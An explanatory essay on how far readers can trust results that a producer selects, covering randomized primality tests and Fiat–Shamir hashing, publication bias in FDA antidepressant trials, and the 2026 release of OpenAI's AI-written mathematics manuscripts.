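Suppose an author reports k bases, none of which is a witness. If n is prime, every base passes, so the top of the fraction is 1. If n is composite, there are two ways to get the same report. With probability c, the author would have picked favourable bases, and then the whole list passes. With probability 1 − c, the author would have drawn the bases properly, and then they all pass with probability at most 4^−k. For the worst composites, those with the most non-witnesses, the ratio is therefore about

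1 / (c + (1 − c) · 4^−k).

For other composites the second term is smaller. But the denominator is always at least c, so the ratio is at most 1/c, however many bases the author lists.

| Bases reported | Ratio if the reader trusts the draw completely | Ratio if c = 1% | Ratio if c = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 64 | 39 | 64 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 91 | 929 |
| 10 | about 1 million | 100 | 9,906 |
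| 40 | about 10^24 | 100 | 10,000 |

When c is 1%, the 35 bases after the first five add almost nothing to the reader's confidence. An author can do more to persuade a doubtful reader by making the random draw easier to trust than by adding more bases.

A factor of 100 may not be enough to justify confidence. About one in 355 odd numbers of 1,024 bits is prime, so a reader who knows nothing else about such a number might start with odds of 1 to 354 that it is prime. The report raises those odds to 100 to 354, a probability of 22%. To reach 99% from the same starting point, the reader would need a factor of about 35,000, and so a c below one in 35,000.

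Dishonesty is only one contribution to c. An honest author may have used faulty software or copied the wrong number. For example, Albrecht and colleagues built a composite that passed GNU GMP's primality test, so anyone who ran the test on that number got a wrong result. The reader has to include in c anything that would have produced the same clean report for a composite.

Looking for suspicious patterns in the list helps little. A cheating author can draw bases at random and discard the ones that expose the number. When a quarter of all bases are non-witnesses, this takes about four draws for each base listed, or 160 draws for a list of forty. An honest author who drew forty bases and reported them all would get such a list about once in 10^24 attempts. The cheat's list is a random sample of the non-witnesses, so its only pattern is that every base passes. Easwaran observes that nobody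 can recognise a sequence as randomly generated just by looking at it, because a random process is as likely to produce any one sequence as any other.

The limit doesn't apply to readers who draw their own bases, because the author's c doesn't affect their draw. Four rounds of their own multiply the odds by at least 256, which is more than the forty reported rounds do when c is 1%. Ten rounds multiply the odds by at least a million, on top of whatever the report contributed.

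### Seeds and fixed lists

An author can try to make the draw checkable by publishing the seed, the starting value from which a program computes its "random" numbers. Readers can then reproduce the list of bases, but they can't tell whether the author tried other seeds first. With five bases and the number 91, about one seed in 3,125 gives only non-witnesses, and a computer can find one almost at once. The same search is hopeless with forty bases and a good generator. But the author can still choose the seed first and then look for a composite number that has no witnesses among the resulting bases.

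Easwaran considers having every author use the same list of bases, taken from the digits of π or a published table of distances between stars. This can work if there is only one number to test and the list is long enough. But mathematicians rarely publish a paper just to say that a particular number is prime. More often, an argument needs at least one prime in some set, and the author chooses which member to present. The author can therefore search the set for a composite that passes the test with the listed bases.

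The search takes longer when the list has more bases. If a quarter of the bases are non-witnesses for each candidate, one candidate in 4^t passes t fixed bases, so the author would have to try about a thousand candidates for five bases and about a million for ten. For lists of small primes, like those in the cryptographic libraries, Arnault's method builds a suitable composite directly and avoids most of the search.

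Neither trick works if outsiders draw the bases after the author has published the number. Election auditors similarly roll dice in public to choose which ballots to check. But this requires a public event with trusted witnesses for every new claim, which is impractical for computers that exchange thousands of proofs a day.

### Fiat–Shamir: computing the draw from the claim

In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed a way to do without the event. It relies on a hash function, a procedure that turns any data into a short, random-looking string. Computing the string is easy, but finding data that produce a given string is practically impossible. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025) explains the method with a student who has answered 100 homework problems and a professor who wants to grade only ten. With the problem sheet included in the hash, as a secure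 version requires, it runs as follows:

1. The student hashes each answer and publishes the 100 results as a commitment, which fixes the answers.
2. The student hashes the problem sheet together with the commitment. A rule agreed in advance turns the result into a number from 1 to 100.
3. The student reveals the answer with that number.
4. The student hashes everything so far, including the revealed answer, to get the next number, and continues until ten answers are open.
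5. Anyone who wants to check recomputes the hashes, confirms that the student opened the right answers, and grades them.

In general, the prover starts with a statement x and a first message m₁, and the first challenge is H(x, m₁), where H is the hash function. The second is H(x, m₁, m₂), and so on. The hash replaces the professor's random choice, so the student has nobody to bribe. Any number of strangers can check the same file and be convinced without talking to the student.

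The hash has to include the statement being proved. If a system hashes only the messages, a dishonest prover can compute the challenges and then change the statement to suit them, just as Easwaran's author fits the number to the bases. Cryptographers have found this mistake in several modern proof systems.

In a primality test, the author would compute each base by hashing n together with the round number. Changing one digit of n then changes all the bases, so the author can no longer build a composite to pass a fixed list of bases.

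The student can still try again in private. Suppose that half the answers are wrong. If the same problem may come up twice, ten challenges all land on right answers with probability 2^−10, or one in 1,024. A student who faces a real professor gets one attempt and almost certainly fails. With the hash function, a student who sees a challenge land on a wrong answer can replace some wrong answer with different nonsense. That changes the commitment and therefore all the challenges. If each try succeeds with probability 2^−s, the chance that at least one of T tries succeeds is

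1 − (1 − 2^−s)^T, which is at most T · 2^−s.

The student has a 63% chance of succeeding within 1,024 tries and a 95% chance within about 3,070. An ordinary laptop can run that many in moments, and nobody sees the failures.

The defence against retries is a larger s. If each try succeeds with probability at most 2^−s, then s must be at least r + log₂ T to keep the producer's overall chance across T tries to at most 2^−r. Forty rounds of Miller–Rabin with hashed bases give s = 80, so a producer who tries 2^40 (about a trillion) of the composites most likely to pass succeeds with probability at most 2^−40, or about one in a trillion. With 2^60 tries, the bound rises to about one in a million. Using 64 rounds lowers it to 2^−68.

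When an author lists some bases, c, the chance that the author picked favourable ones, depends on the author's honesty and competence, which the reader has to guess. Hashing the bases replaces this chance with T · 2^−s, which depends on how much computing power a producer could use. The reader can estimate that quantity without knowing anything about the producer's character.

### The 2025 attack

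The bound on repeated tries assumes that every hash is a fresh random draw. Cryptographers call this assumption the random oracle model. David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern proved in 1996 that Fiat–Shamir is secure under it. But a real hash function is a fixed program that anyone can read. In the early 2000s, researchers devised protocols that are safe when the challenges are live and random but fail when a hash function supplies them. These examples were so contrived that many programmers saw no danger to real systems.

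In early 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed how to prove false statements in a commercially available system. It used a protocol called GKR, which lets someone prove that a program gives a certain output on a secret input. For example, a student could prove that they have answers the grading program marks as correct, without revealing the answers. The system hashes the program so that the student can't replace it later. It uses further hashes to select the steps of the computation that the verifier will inspect.

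The researchers wrote a program that contains the code of the hash function, and gave it its own hash as part of the secret input. The program can then compute which steps the verifier will inspect and arrange its internal workings so that those steps look right. The verifier then accepts an output that the program never produced. Changing the hash function doesn't help, because the attacker can copy the new one into the program. Increasing s doesn't help either, because the attack doesn't depend on repeated tries.

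They also showed how to hide this code inside a program for any task. A rigged grading program gives every set of answers the same grade as the original, so someone who tests it on sample homework will find nothing wrong. Yet its author can use it to "prove" that wrong answers passed. The attack works only if the verifier accepts a program that the attacker has tampered with. It didn't break the hash functions, or GKR with a live verifier who draws the challenges.

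Polyhedra, which offered the system as Expander, quickly released a patch based on a change the researchers had suggested. A month later, Arnon and Yogev (2025) proposed another change in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*. According to Quanta Magazine, both changes require the program under test to be less complex than the hash function, so that the program can't contain the code that computes the challenges. Some applications may not work under that restriction, and Rothblum cautioned that blocking this attack doesn't rule out others.

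Experts disagree about how serious the danger is. Blockchains use Fiat–Shamir proofs to certify computations by outside servers, so a false proof could be worth a lot of money. Eylon Yogev believes that attackers could steal some of it this way, and Ran Canetti worries that someone could slip the malicious code into complex software unnoticed. Justin Thaler is more concerned, in the near term, about ordinary bugs in how programmers implement Fiat–Shamir. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, calls the vulnerable situations "still highly contrived" and expects no practical break. Cryptographers haven't abandoned Fiat–Shamir, and *Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Orrù, 2026), a draft specification from March 2026, sets out a general procedure for applying it.

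The attack has no obvious counterpart when an author hashes n to get Miller–Rabin bases, because a number can't compute the hash function and change in response to the output. But hashed bases still give a weaker kind of assurance than bases the reader draws at random. The 4^−t bound is proved for random draws, and applying it to hashed bases requires also assuming that the hash function's outputs behave like random draws.

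### When a rerun settles the matter

Whether a number is prime doesn't depend on who tests it or when. The reader has the number, the test takes little computation at the sizes used in cryptography, and a new random draw gives the full guarantee. Under these conditions Jackson's answer is complete, and the reader can ignore the author's list.

Sometimes only one of the two possible results needs a rerun. If Miller–Rabin finds a witness, the author can publish it, and any reader can prove with a single calculation that the number is composite, however the author found the witness. The same is true of a laboratory method, discussed by Fallis in 1997, that uses DNA to look for a Hamiltonian path, a route that visits every point of a network exactly once. The experimenter mixes strands that represent the points and the links between them, then filters out all but those that could represent a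 complete route. If any strands remain, the experimenter can read off the path and publish it for anyone to check. If none remain, there is very probably no path, but the experimenter can only report an empty test tube. A reader without a laboratory has to trust that report, so the 1/c limit applies in full.

Many reports describe trials that readers can't readily repeat, as with the empty test tube. Easwaran mentions analyses that destroy the only sample of a meteorite, experiments that need the Large Hadron Collider, and medical comparisons that would be unethical to repeat once one treatment looks far better. Outsiders also can't repeat an AI company's tests of an unreleased model, because they can't draw new outputs from it. They can once the model is released, but a long test may still cost more than most readers can pay.

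Suppose a company reports that its unreleased model solved all 20 tasks in a random sample. A model that could solve only half of such tasks would do this about once in a million honest draws. But if a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that the company would have picked easy tasks, or redrawn the sample until the model did well, the report should lower the reader's odds that the model is this weak by a factor of at most 20. Another 20 reported successes would not change this limit, while an independent witness to the draw who reduced the 5% chance to 0.5% would raise it to 200. If the company lets the reader choose five new tasks at random and watch the model solve them, those five successes can lower the odds by a factor of up to 32, which is more than the 20 reported successes can.

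As Jackson says, an author's earlier trials are irrelevant to whether a number is prime. But although new trials of a model measure how well it performs now, they can't recover the failures that a company left out of its report.

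## Antidepressant trials: the published studies and the full list

Drug companies run several trials of a new medicine before applying to sell it, and doctors learn about those trials mainly from medical journals. If the disappointing trials are never published, a doctor can't discover their results by reading more of the published ones. Researchers call this publication bias. It is usually hard to measure because nobody outside the companies has a list of the unpublished trials, but such a list exists for antidepressants sold in the United States.

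A company seeking approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must register every trial it intends to use in its application and state in advance how it will analyse the data. After the trials, it hands over the raw data, and FDA statisticians run their own analyses. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with the journal articles in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*. An ordinary reader could not easily have done the same, because for the eight older drugs the researchers relied on paper copies that colleagues had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act.

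### What reached the journals

The files covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. Each trial compared a drug with a placebo as a short-term treatment for depression. The FDA counted a trial as positive if the drug did significantly better on the primary outcome, the main measure the company had named in advance. It counted 38 trials as positive and 24 as negative. Turner and colleagues classed the other 12 as questionable, for example because the drug did better only on several secondary measures.

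| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive against the verdict | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

Of the 51 trials in print, 48 looked positive, which is 94%. In the FDA's files the share was 38 of 74, or 51%.

The 11 trials in the fourth column failed on their primary outcome, but the journal articles presented another, favourable result as if it were the main one. Nine of the articles omitted the primary result, and two gave it little prominence.

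Selection also made the drugs look stronger. A drug's effect size is the difference between the average results on drug and placebo, divided by the standard deviation of patients' results. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The average effect was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, an increase of 32%. For individual drugs, the increase ranged from 11% to 69%. Using only the FDA's data, Turner and colleagues found an effect of 0.37 for the trials that journals published and 0.15 for those they didn't. So roughly 0.06 of the 0.10 increase came from missing trials, and 0.04 from the way the articles reported the rest.

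An error of this size can lead researchers to plan a trial that is too small. If they expect an effect of 0.41, they need about 94 patients per group for the usual 80% chance of a significant result. If the true effect is 0.31, they need about 164 per group, and with 94 their chance of a significant result is only 57%.

When Turner and colleagues combined all the trials of each drug, each of the 12 drugs beat placebo. A later and much larger analysis, *Comparative efficacy and acceptability of 21 antidepressant drugs for the acute treatment*, drew on 522 trials, including unpublished ones, and found that all 21 drugs beat placebo, mostly by modest amounts. Such modest effects also explain why so many trials failed. A trial that compares 75 patients on a drug with an effect size of 0.31 to 75 on placebo produces a significant result a little under half the time.

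Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had withheld the missing trials or journals had rejected them. They may also have slightly overcounted the missing trials, because they ignored articles that covered several trials.

### Why a larger sample would not have helped

Suppose a doctor picks 20 of the 51 published trials at random. On average, 18.8 of them (94%) will look positive, and there is a 22% chance that all 20 will. Reading all 51 removes the sampling error and shows that exactly 48 look positive. The gap between 94% and 51% stays the same, because the doctor has still not read any of the 23 unpublished trials.

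More careful grading would have closed about half of the gap. A doctor who obtained each published trial's original plan and graded the trial on its primary outcome would have counted 37 of the 51 trials as positive, or 73%.

Even the number of trials alone would have been useful. A doctor who knew that there had been 74, and assumed that none of the missing ones was positive, would have estimated that 48 of the 74, or 65%, were positive. That assumption was right for 22 of the 23 missing trials. Most of the remaining error came from the 11 trials that the journals had presented as positive.

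The journals alone did contain a warning sign. If the true effect were 0.41, trials with 150 patients split equally between drug and placebo would succeed about 71% of the time. At that rate, by a rough calculation, a set of 51 trials would have 48 or more successes about once in 20,000 sets. But the calculation doesn't show how many trials are missing or what they found. Turner and colleagues noted that researchers had many statistical tests for selective reporting, but that none could reliably detect it or rule it out.

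### Newer drugs and trial registration

A follow-up by Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, covered four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA's files held 30 trials of these drugs, with 13,747 patients. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and seven of the 15 negative ones (47%). For the older drugs, journals accurately reported 11% of negative trials by the follow-up's count, which differs by one trial from the 2008 count.

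Journals never published six of the other eight negative trials. The last two appeared only in a joint article, which reported a significant benefit after pooling their data and handling dropouts differently than planned. When the follow-up pooled the results of the planned analyses, the effect was 0.10, well within the range of chance. If we count these two trials as positive, 17 of the 24 published trials (71%) looked positive, compared with a true share of 50%.

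Five of the six unpublished trials tested the same drug, vilazodone. The FDA's files listed seven trials of it, five of them negative, but journals published only the two positive ones. Two review articles did mention the other five, and one, citing the FDA's files, called them "astonishingly unfavorable". For the two newest drugs, levomilnacipran and vortioxetine, journals reported every trial accurately.

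Average inflation of the effect size fell from 0.10 for the older drugs to 0.05 for the newer ones, and disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved. The result for approved doses is weaker evidence of honest reporting than it seems, because the FDA approves the doses that did well in trials, and leaving out the others removes many of the poor results.

The rules had changed between the two groups of drugs. The US government opened a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but few companies used it at first. In 2004 a committee of leading medical journal editors announced that they would publish a trial only if it had been registered before it began, and the registration rate then rose by 73% within five months. A 2007 law required many trials to be registered and added a public database of results.

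The follow-up's list of the 30 newer trials gives a public registry number for 22. Journals published all 22, counting the two in the joint article. Of the eight without a number, six remained unpublished. This would be expected if registration makes a trial hard to hide, but five of the six were trials of vilazodone, so one company's habits could also explain it. Turner and colleagues think the new rules probably played a major part in the improvement, but add that lawsuits and bad publicity might have caused much of it anyway.

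Registration also depends on enforcement. By the time of the follow-up, the US government had left more than $5 billion in potential fines uncollected, and many journals still published trials that researchers had registered late or not at all. Turner and colleagues favour a format called Registered Reports, in which a journal provisionally accepts or rejects a study before anyone knows the results. More than 300 journals offered it by late 2021, but few of the major medical ones did.

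### When silence counts as bad news

The doctor who assumes the worst about missing trials is following an argument that the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published separately in 1981. They showed that a producer who is free to hide bad results may still reveal everything if readers are suspicious enough.

Suppose that each company has one trial result, equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and wants readers to think as highly of its drug as possible. If readers assumed that a silent company had the average result of 3, companies with a 4 or 5 would gain by publishing. The remaining silent companies would then have an average of 2, so those with a 3 would publish too. That would lower the average to 1.5, so companies with a 2 would also publish. Only companies with a 1 would stay silent, and readers could infer their result. Economists call this unravelling.

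The argument needs several assumptions:

- Readers know that the company has a result.
- The company can withhold the result but can't misreport it.
- Publishing costs nothing.
- The company always wants a higher estimate, and readers know this and draw the right conclusion from silence.

The antidepressant trials violated at least the first two conditions. Few doctors knew how many trials the companies had run, and 11 articles each presented a failed trial as a success.

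In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested whether people draw the right conclusion from silence. Participants played a simple game in which senders with private information chose whether to disclose it to receivers. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. How much senders withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and on average their expectations were correct.

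In the example with five results, a little misplaced trust is enough to stop the unravelling. If readers value silence at 2.5 instead of 1, companies with a 1 or a 2 do better by hiding their result. The experiment suggests that people in the companies' position are good at judging how much trust they can exploit. It also suggests that readers can learn from feedback, but doctors seldom find out what an unpublished trial showed.

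### When the best results tell more than random ones

Sometimes a reader sees only a few results, chosen by the producer. Candidates for some French teaching posts draw two subjects at random and choose which one to present. The examiner sees one performance but knows it is the better of two. Di Tillio and colleagues found that the examiner learns more from the better performance than from a random one if the noise in the results is normally distributed, and less if it is exponentially distributed.

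In the simplest version of their model, each result is the true quality plus random noise. To see how large the effect can be, suppose a drug either does nothing (quality 0) or works (quality 2), and the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1. A reader approves the drug if the reported result exceeds a cutoff, which the reader sets so that 5% of useless drugs pass.

With one random result, the cutoff is 1.64, and 36% of the drugs that work fall below it. If the company reports the best of ten results and the reader knows this, the cutoff rises to 2.57, and only 3.5% of the drugs that work fall below it. Useless and working drugs are easier to tell apart because the best of ten results has a standard deviation of 0.59, compared with 1 for a single result.

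The same calculation gives different results for other kinds of noise:

| Noise | Working drugs missed, one random result | Working drugs missed, best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36% | 3.5% |
| Gumbel | 68% | 68% |
| Exponential | 63% | 68% |

The Gumbel distribution marks the boundary. If F(x) is the probability that the noise is at most x, the probability that the highest of k independent draws is at most x is F(x)^k. For Gumbel noise, F(x) = exp(−e^(−x)), so

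F(x)^k = exp(−k · e^(−x)) = F(x − ln k).

Taking the best of k therefore adds ln k to the noise and changes nothing else. A reader who knows k can subtract ln k and learns exactly as much as from one random result. In general, a larger pool helps the reader if ln(−ln F(x)) is a concave function of x and hurts if it is convex. For Gumbel noise, this function is the straight line −x.

As the pool grows without limit, a reader eventually learns the drug's quality exactly if the noise is normal, but never does if it is exponential. Di Tillio and colleagues show that distributions arbitrarily close to one with an exponential upper tail can give the opposite result in this limit. A reader relying on a very large pool therefore needs to know how often extreme luck occurs, but ordinary data contain few examples of it.

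Readers learn less from a producer who reports everything above a fixed threshold than from one who reports the best of a known number. With normal noise, a threshold always makes a reported result less informative. Suppose that journals print only results above 1.64. The printed results then average 2.06 for useless drugs and 2.59 for working drugs, a gap of about 0.5, compared with 2 before selection. Journals that favour significant results are closer to this rule than to "best of ten", so the favourable best-of-ten case gives little reason to trust the published antidepressant trials.

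Publishing only the results that reach the threshold hides how many did not. In the example, 5% of trials of useless drugs and 64% of trials of working ones are published, so a reader who knows how many trials a company ran on a drug can often tell whether it works by counting the published ones.

When reading results takes a lot of effort and collecting them takes little, a reader can sometimes do better by agreeing in advance to look at only one. The company then has a reason to collect many results and show the best. If the noise is normally distributed, the reader can learn a lot from that one result, but only if they can correctly predict how many the company will collect.

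### When the size of the full record is unknown

A reader who mistakes the best of ten results for a random one keeps the cutoff at 1.64 and approves 40% of useless drugs instead of 5%. Knowing that the company selected the result isn't enough to avoid this error. If the reader sets the cutoff for ten results but the company had 100, the reader still approves 40% of useless drugs, because 100 results are ten sets of ten, and each set has a 5% chance of producing a pass for a useless drug. Overestimating the number of results also causes errors. A reader who assumes there were ten when there was only one rejects 71% of the drugs that work.

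Readers can tolerate some uncertainty about how many results the shown one was chosen from. A 2018 version of Di Tillio and colleagues' paper considers a reader who thinks a result is equally likely to be a random one or the better of two. With normal noise, this reader often still does better than with a result known to be random, except when strongly inclined to approve from the start. With Gumbel noise, any uncertainty about the number leaves the reader worse off.

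They also found that selection can help a reader who doesn't suspect it. In the drug example, showing such a reader the better of two results raises the share of useless drugs approved from 5% to 10%, but cuts the share of working drugs missed from 36% to 13%. If the 5% standard reflected the reader's real priorities, that is an improvement. With the best of ten, the reader misses almost no working drugs but approves 40% of the useless ones, which by the same standard is much worse than seeing a random result. The reader can't tell whether selection helped or hurt without knowing how many results there were to choose from. Someone who sees one published score for a chatbot that may have had many private variants, or OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts without a count of the failed attempts, has the same problem.

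Unravelling also stops when readers don't know whether a company has anything to reveal. Suppose that, in the earlier example with results from 1 to 5, half of all companies have run no trial and readers can't tell which. A silent company may then have nothing to hide, so readers value its drug at about 2.6. They therefore overrate companies with a 1 or a 2, which stay silent, and underrate companies that ran no trial, whose drugs are worth 3 on average. A complete public register of trials would correct both errors, because readers could see which silent companies had a result to report.

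## OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics manuscripts

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts, most of them the work of an AI model it had not released. Anyone could read them, but OpenAI had chosen the problems and decided which results to show. Unlike the antidepressant makers, it said roughly how many problems the model had tried and supplied machine-checked proofs for many of the results.

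### From the first announcements to the release

OpenAI had published selected results before. In August, its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results". Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that the company hadn't said how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown confirmed that the company's model had failed on other major problems but didn't say how many, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

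On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Later that month it announced that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company did not name the problems or say when it would publish the proofs. Mathematicians complained that they had nothing to check.

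The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), a panel based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, began work the same month. It calls itself independent of the AI labs, but Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI set it up. The panel surveyed mathematicians, received more than 600 replies, and issued recommendations on 29 September. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) first asks labs to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use. Labs that continue should publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost, and should formalise the proofs as far as possible. A lab that releases many results at once should also explain how it chose the problems and how many others of comparable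 difficulty the model failed to solve.

OpenAI released the manuscripts a week later, on 6 October, in a public GitHub repository. It grouped them into 372 families. A family can contain a main result, companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The results came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. Most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

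A problem appears in the release only if OpenAI gave it to the model, the model produced an apparent full or partial solution, and OpenAI judged the result significant enough to publish.

OpenAI followed some of AGMAI's advice. It gave the number of problems attempted and summarised the model's reasoning for ten families. But it did not name the model, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes that OpenAI released no data on which problems the model failed to solve. Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI published the prompts. Leech and colleagues say it did for the same ten families, while International Business Times, citing *Scientific American*, says it did not.

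Counts of the machine-checked proofs vary too. On 29 November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) put the share at about 42% of the main results, the same figure that Leech and colleagues gave in October. That month, Hindustan Times counted 127 of the 372 problems, or 34%, and Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics* counted 300 results. Since 300 is about 42% of 722, the percentage may refer to individual results rather than families. OpenAI had promised to add more machine-checked proofs, so the unchanged figure in late November may be out of date. If 42% of families have such a proof, 216 do not. If the count of 127 is right, 245 do not.

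### What a machine-checked proof settles

Lean verifies every step of a proof, so the producer has no sample to influence. A proof that passes is no less valid even if the model failed on thousands of other problems or made many false starts on this one. Readers can also run the check on their own computers. Leech and colleagues point to an outsider who did this for the result on the zeros of the zeta function.

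The check applies to the formal statement, which may differ from the statement in the paper. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen et al., 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's release. One manuscript requires a two-dimensional simplicial complex (a shape built from points, edges and triangles), but the formal version leaves out this requirement, as OpenAI's own documentation acknowledges. Such an omission makes the formal result stronger than the paper needs if the paper claims that every two-dimensional complex has some property, but weaker than it needs if the paper claims that a two-dimensional complex with the property exists.

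A mismatch can also make a theorem trivial. Qiu and colleagues examine a case from a different Lean project, involving a sequence of random steps like the gains and losses in a fair game. Each step should average zero given what the players know beforehand, and they should learn its value only once it has happened. The original formal definition required them to know the value beforehand. If a value is already known and its average is zero, it must be zero. Lean accepted the theorem because it was true, but it covered only games in which nobody ever wins or loses anything.

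To rule out such problems, someone has to read the formal statement and the definitions behind it, which is usually far less work than reading the proof. For the main theorem of a Lean project on Brownian motion, a model of random movement, a dependency tool cut the number of items to read from 227 to 14. The result on the zeta function is even easier to check. Leech and colleagues note that its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard mathematical library, which leaves little room for a mistake or a trick.

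AI systems can help with this reading but are not yet reliable enough to do it alone. Qiu and colleagues gave six language models 197 cases from existing projects and asked whether the formal and informal versions matched. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, got 82.7% right. The versions did not match in 110 of the cases, but the researchers had searched project histories for likely discrepancies, so this doesn't show how common mismatches are. They also left out OpenAI's repositories, whose development history they could not trace.

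*What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) comes closest to a systematic reading of OpenAI's formal statements, covering 38 of the 372 families. An AI system read each family and, where it could, compared the formal statement with the paper. It labelled 19 families as having a machine-checked main result, judged the formal statement faithful in 17 of them, and did not fully examine the other two. This is encouraging, but Xie chose the families for their prominence and did not run any of the Lean code. Even if the 17 had been a random sample and the AI's judgments perfect, the formal statement could still differ from the paper in up to 16% of the formalised families, at 95% confidence.

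Even when the theorem statements in a paper and its Lean proof match, the written proof may still be wrong. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares OpenAI's September paper with the accompanying Lean proof and finds that the arguments diverge. At one step, the paper takes out the fourth power of a function where the Lean proof takes out the square, and the Lean proof doesn't need a result that the paper cites. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who led the study, still thinks the Lean code contains a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem is secure either way, but a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the paper must check that step separately.

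### What 30 random papers would show

For families without a machine-checked proof, readers have only the written arguments, many of which are hard to follow. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

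OpenAI published nothing on about 3,600 of the problems, and a number that large is a reason for concern about the 216 families without a Lean proof. If OpenAI's checks wrongly passed 1% of failed attempts, that would be about 36 wrong solutions. Nearly all of them would be in those 216 families, since Lean does not accept invalid proofs, so about one in six of the families would be wrong. If the checks wrongly passed only 0.1%, there would be about four wrong solutions, or one in 54 families. OpenAI hasn't published this error rate, so readers can't tell from the number of failed attempts alone which case is closer to the truth.

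A random draw could justify confidence. Suppose mathematicians pick 30 of the 216 families at random and read the main paper in each. The table shows the chance that they find nothing wrong.

| Faulty families among the 216 | Share faulty | Chance that all 30 are clean |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 55% |
| 10 | 5% | 22% |
| 19 | 9% | 5.1% |
| 20 | 9% | 4.3% |
| 36 | 17% | 0.3% |

Thirty clean papers would therefore justify 95% confidence that at most 19 of the 216 families, or about 9%, are faulty. If the set had 245 families, the limit would be 21, also about 9%. If the readers found one faulty paper among the 30, the limit for the 216 would rise to 14%. They would need 51 clean papers to bring the limit below 5%, and 136 of the 216 to bring it below 1%.

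These figures assume that a reader notices any fault in a paper. If readers catch the faults in only half of the faulty papers, the limit after 30 clean reports rises to about 19%. Readers may miss faults because some of the manuscripts run to nearly 200 pages. They should agree beforehand on what counts as a fault, because mathematicians often accept proofs whose mistakes they can repair.

Some papers also rely on others in the release. One proof concerns a version of Hilbert's tenth problem that asks whether an algorithm can tell if an equation has solutions in fractions. It depends on two other new results from the release, and Xie lists none of the three as formalised. A reader who picks such a paper for a spot-check also has to check the papers it relies on, or the spot-check will miss any errors carried over from them.

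A random sample would be easy to draw. OpenAI keeps earlier versions public when it corrects a manuscript, so a checker can sample from the set as it stood on 6 October. Sampling from the current versions would miss errors that OpenAI has already corrected.

Nobody appears to have published such a check. Xie's 38 families are the largest organised reading, but Xie selected them for prominence and states that the survey does not verify the proofs. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts, the sample size in the example, but chose them from his own field, number theory. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that only seven struck him as relevant, and that only one had a Lean verification. The 9% limit does not follow from his reading, because he was not certifying the 30 as correct and number theory may not be typical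 of the release.

### Withdrawals and corrections

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of the release. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts on unsolved math problems*, a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI revised another 14, repairing some proofs, correcting some statements and clarifying hypotheses. One correction only concerned an outdated citation. In late November, Infobae still reported three withdrawals and said some of the revised papers had contained errors that invalidated their conclusions.

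At least 17 of the 722 manuscripts needed correction on the first day, and at least three, the ones withdrawn, had problems that OpenAI could not repair. Calculating a rate from either number requires knowing how many papers someone had checked. Three withdrawals would be 10% of 30 checked papers but less than 1% of 400. Dividing 17 by 722 gives about 2%, but that calculation counts manuscripts that nobody has read closely as clean.

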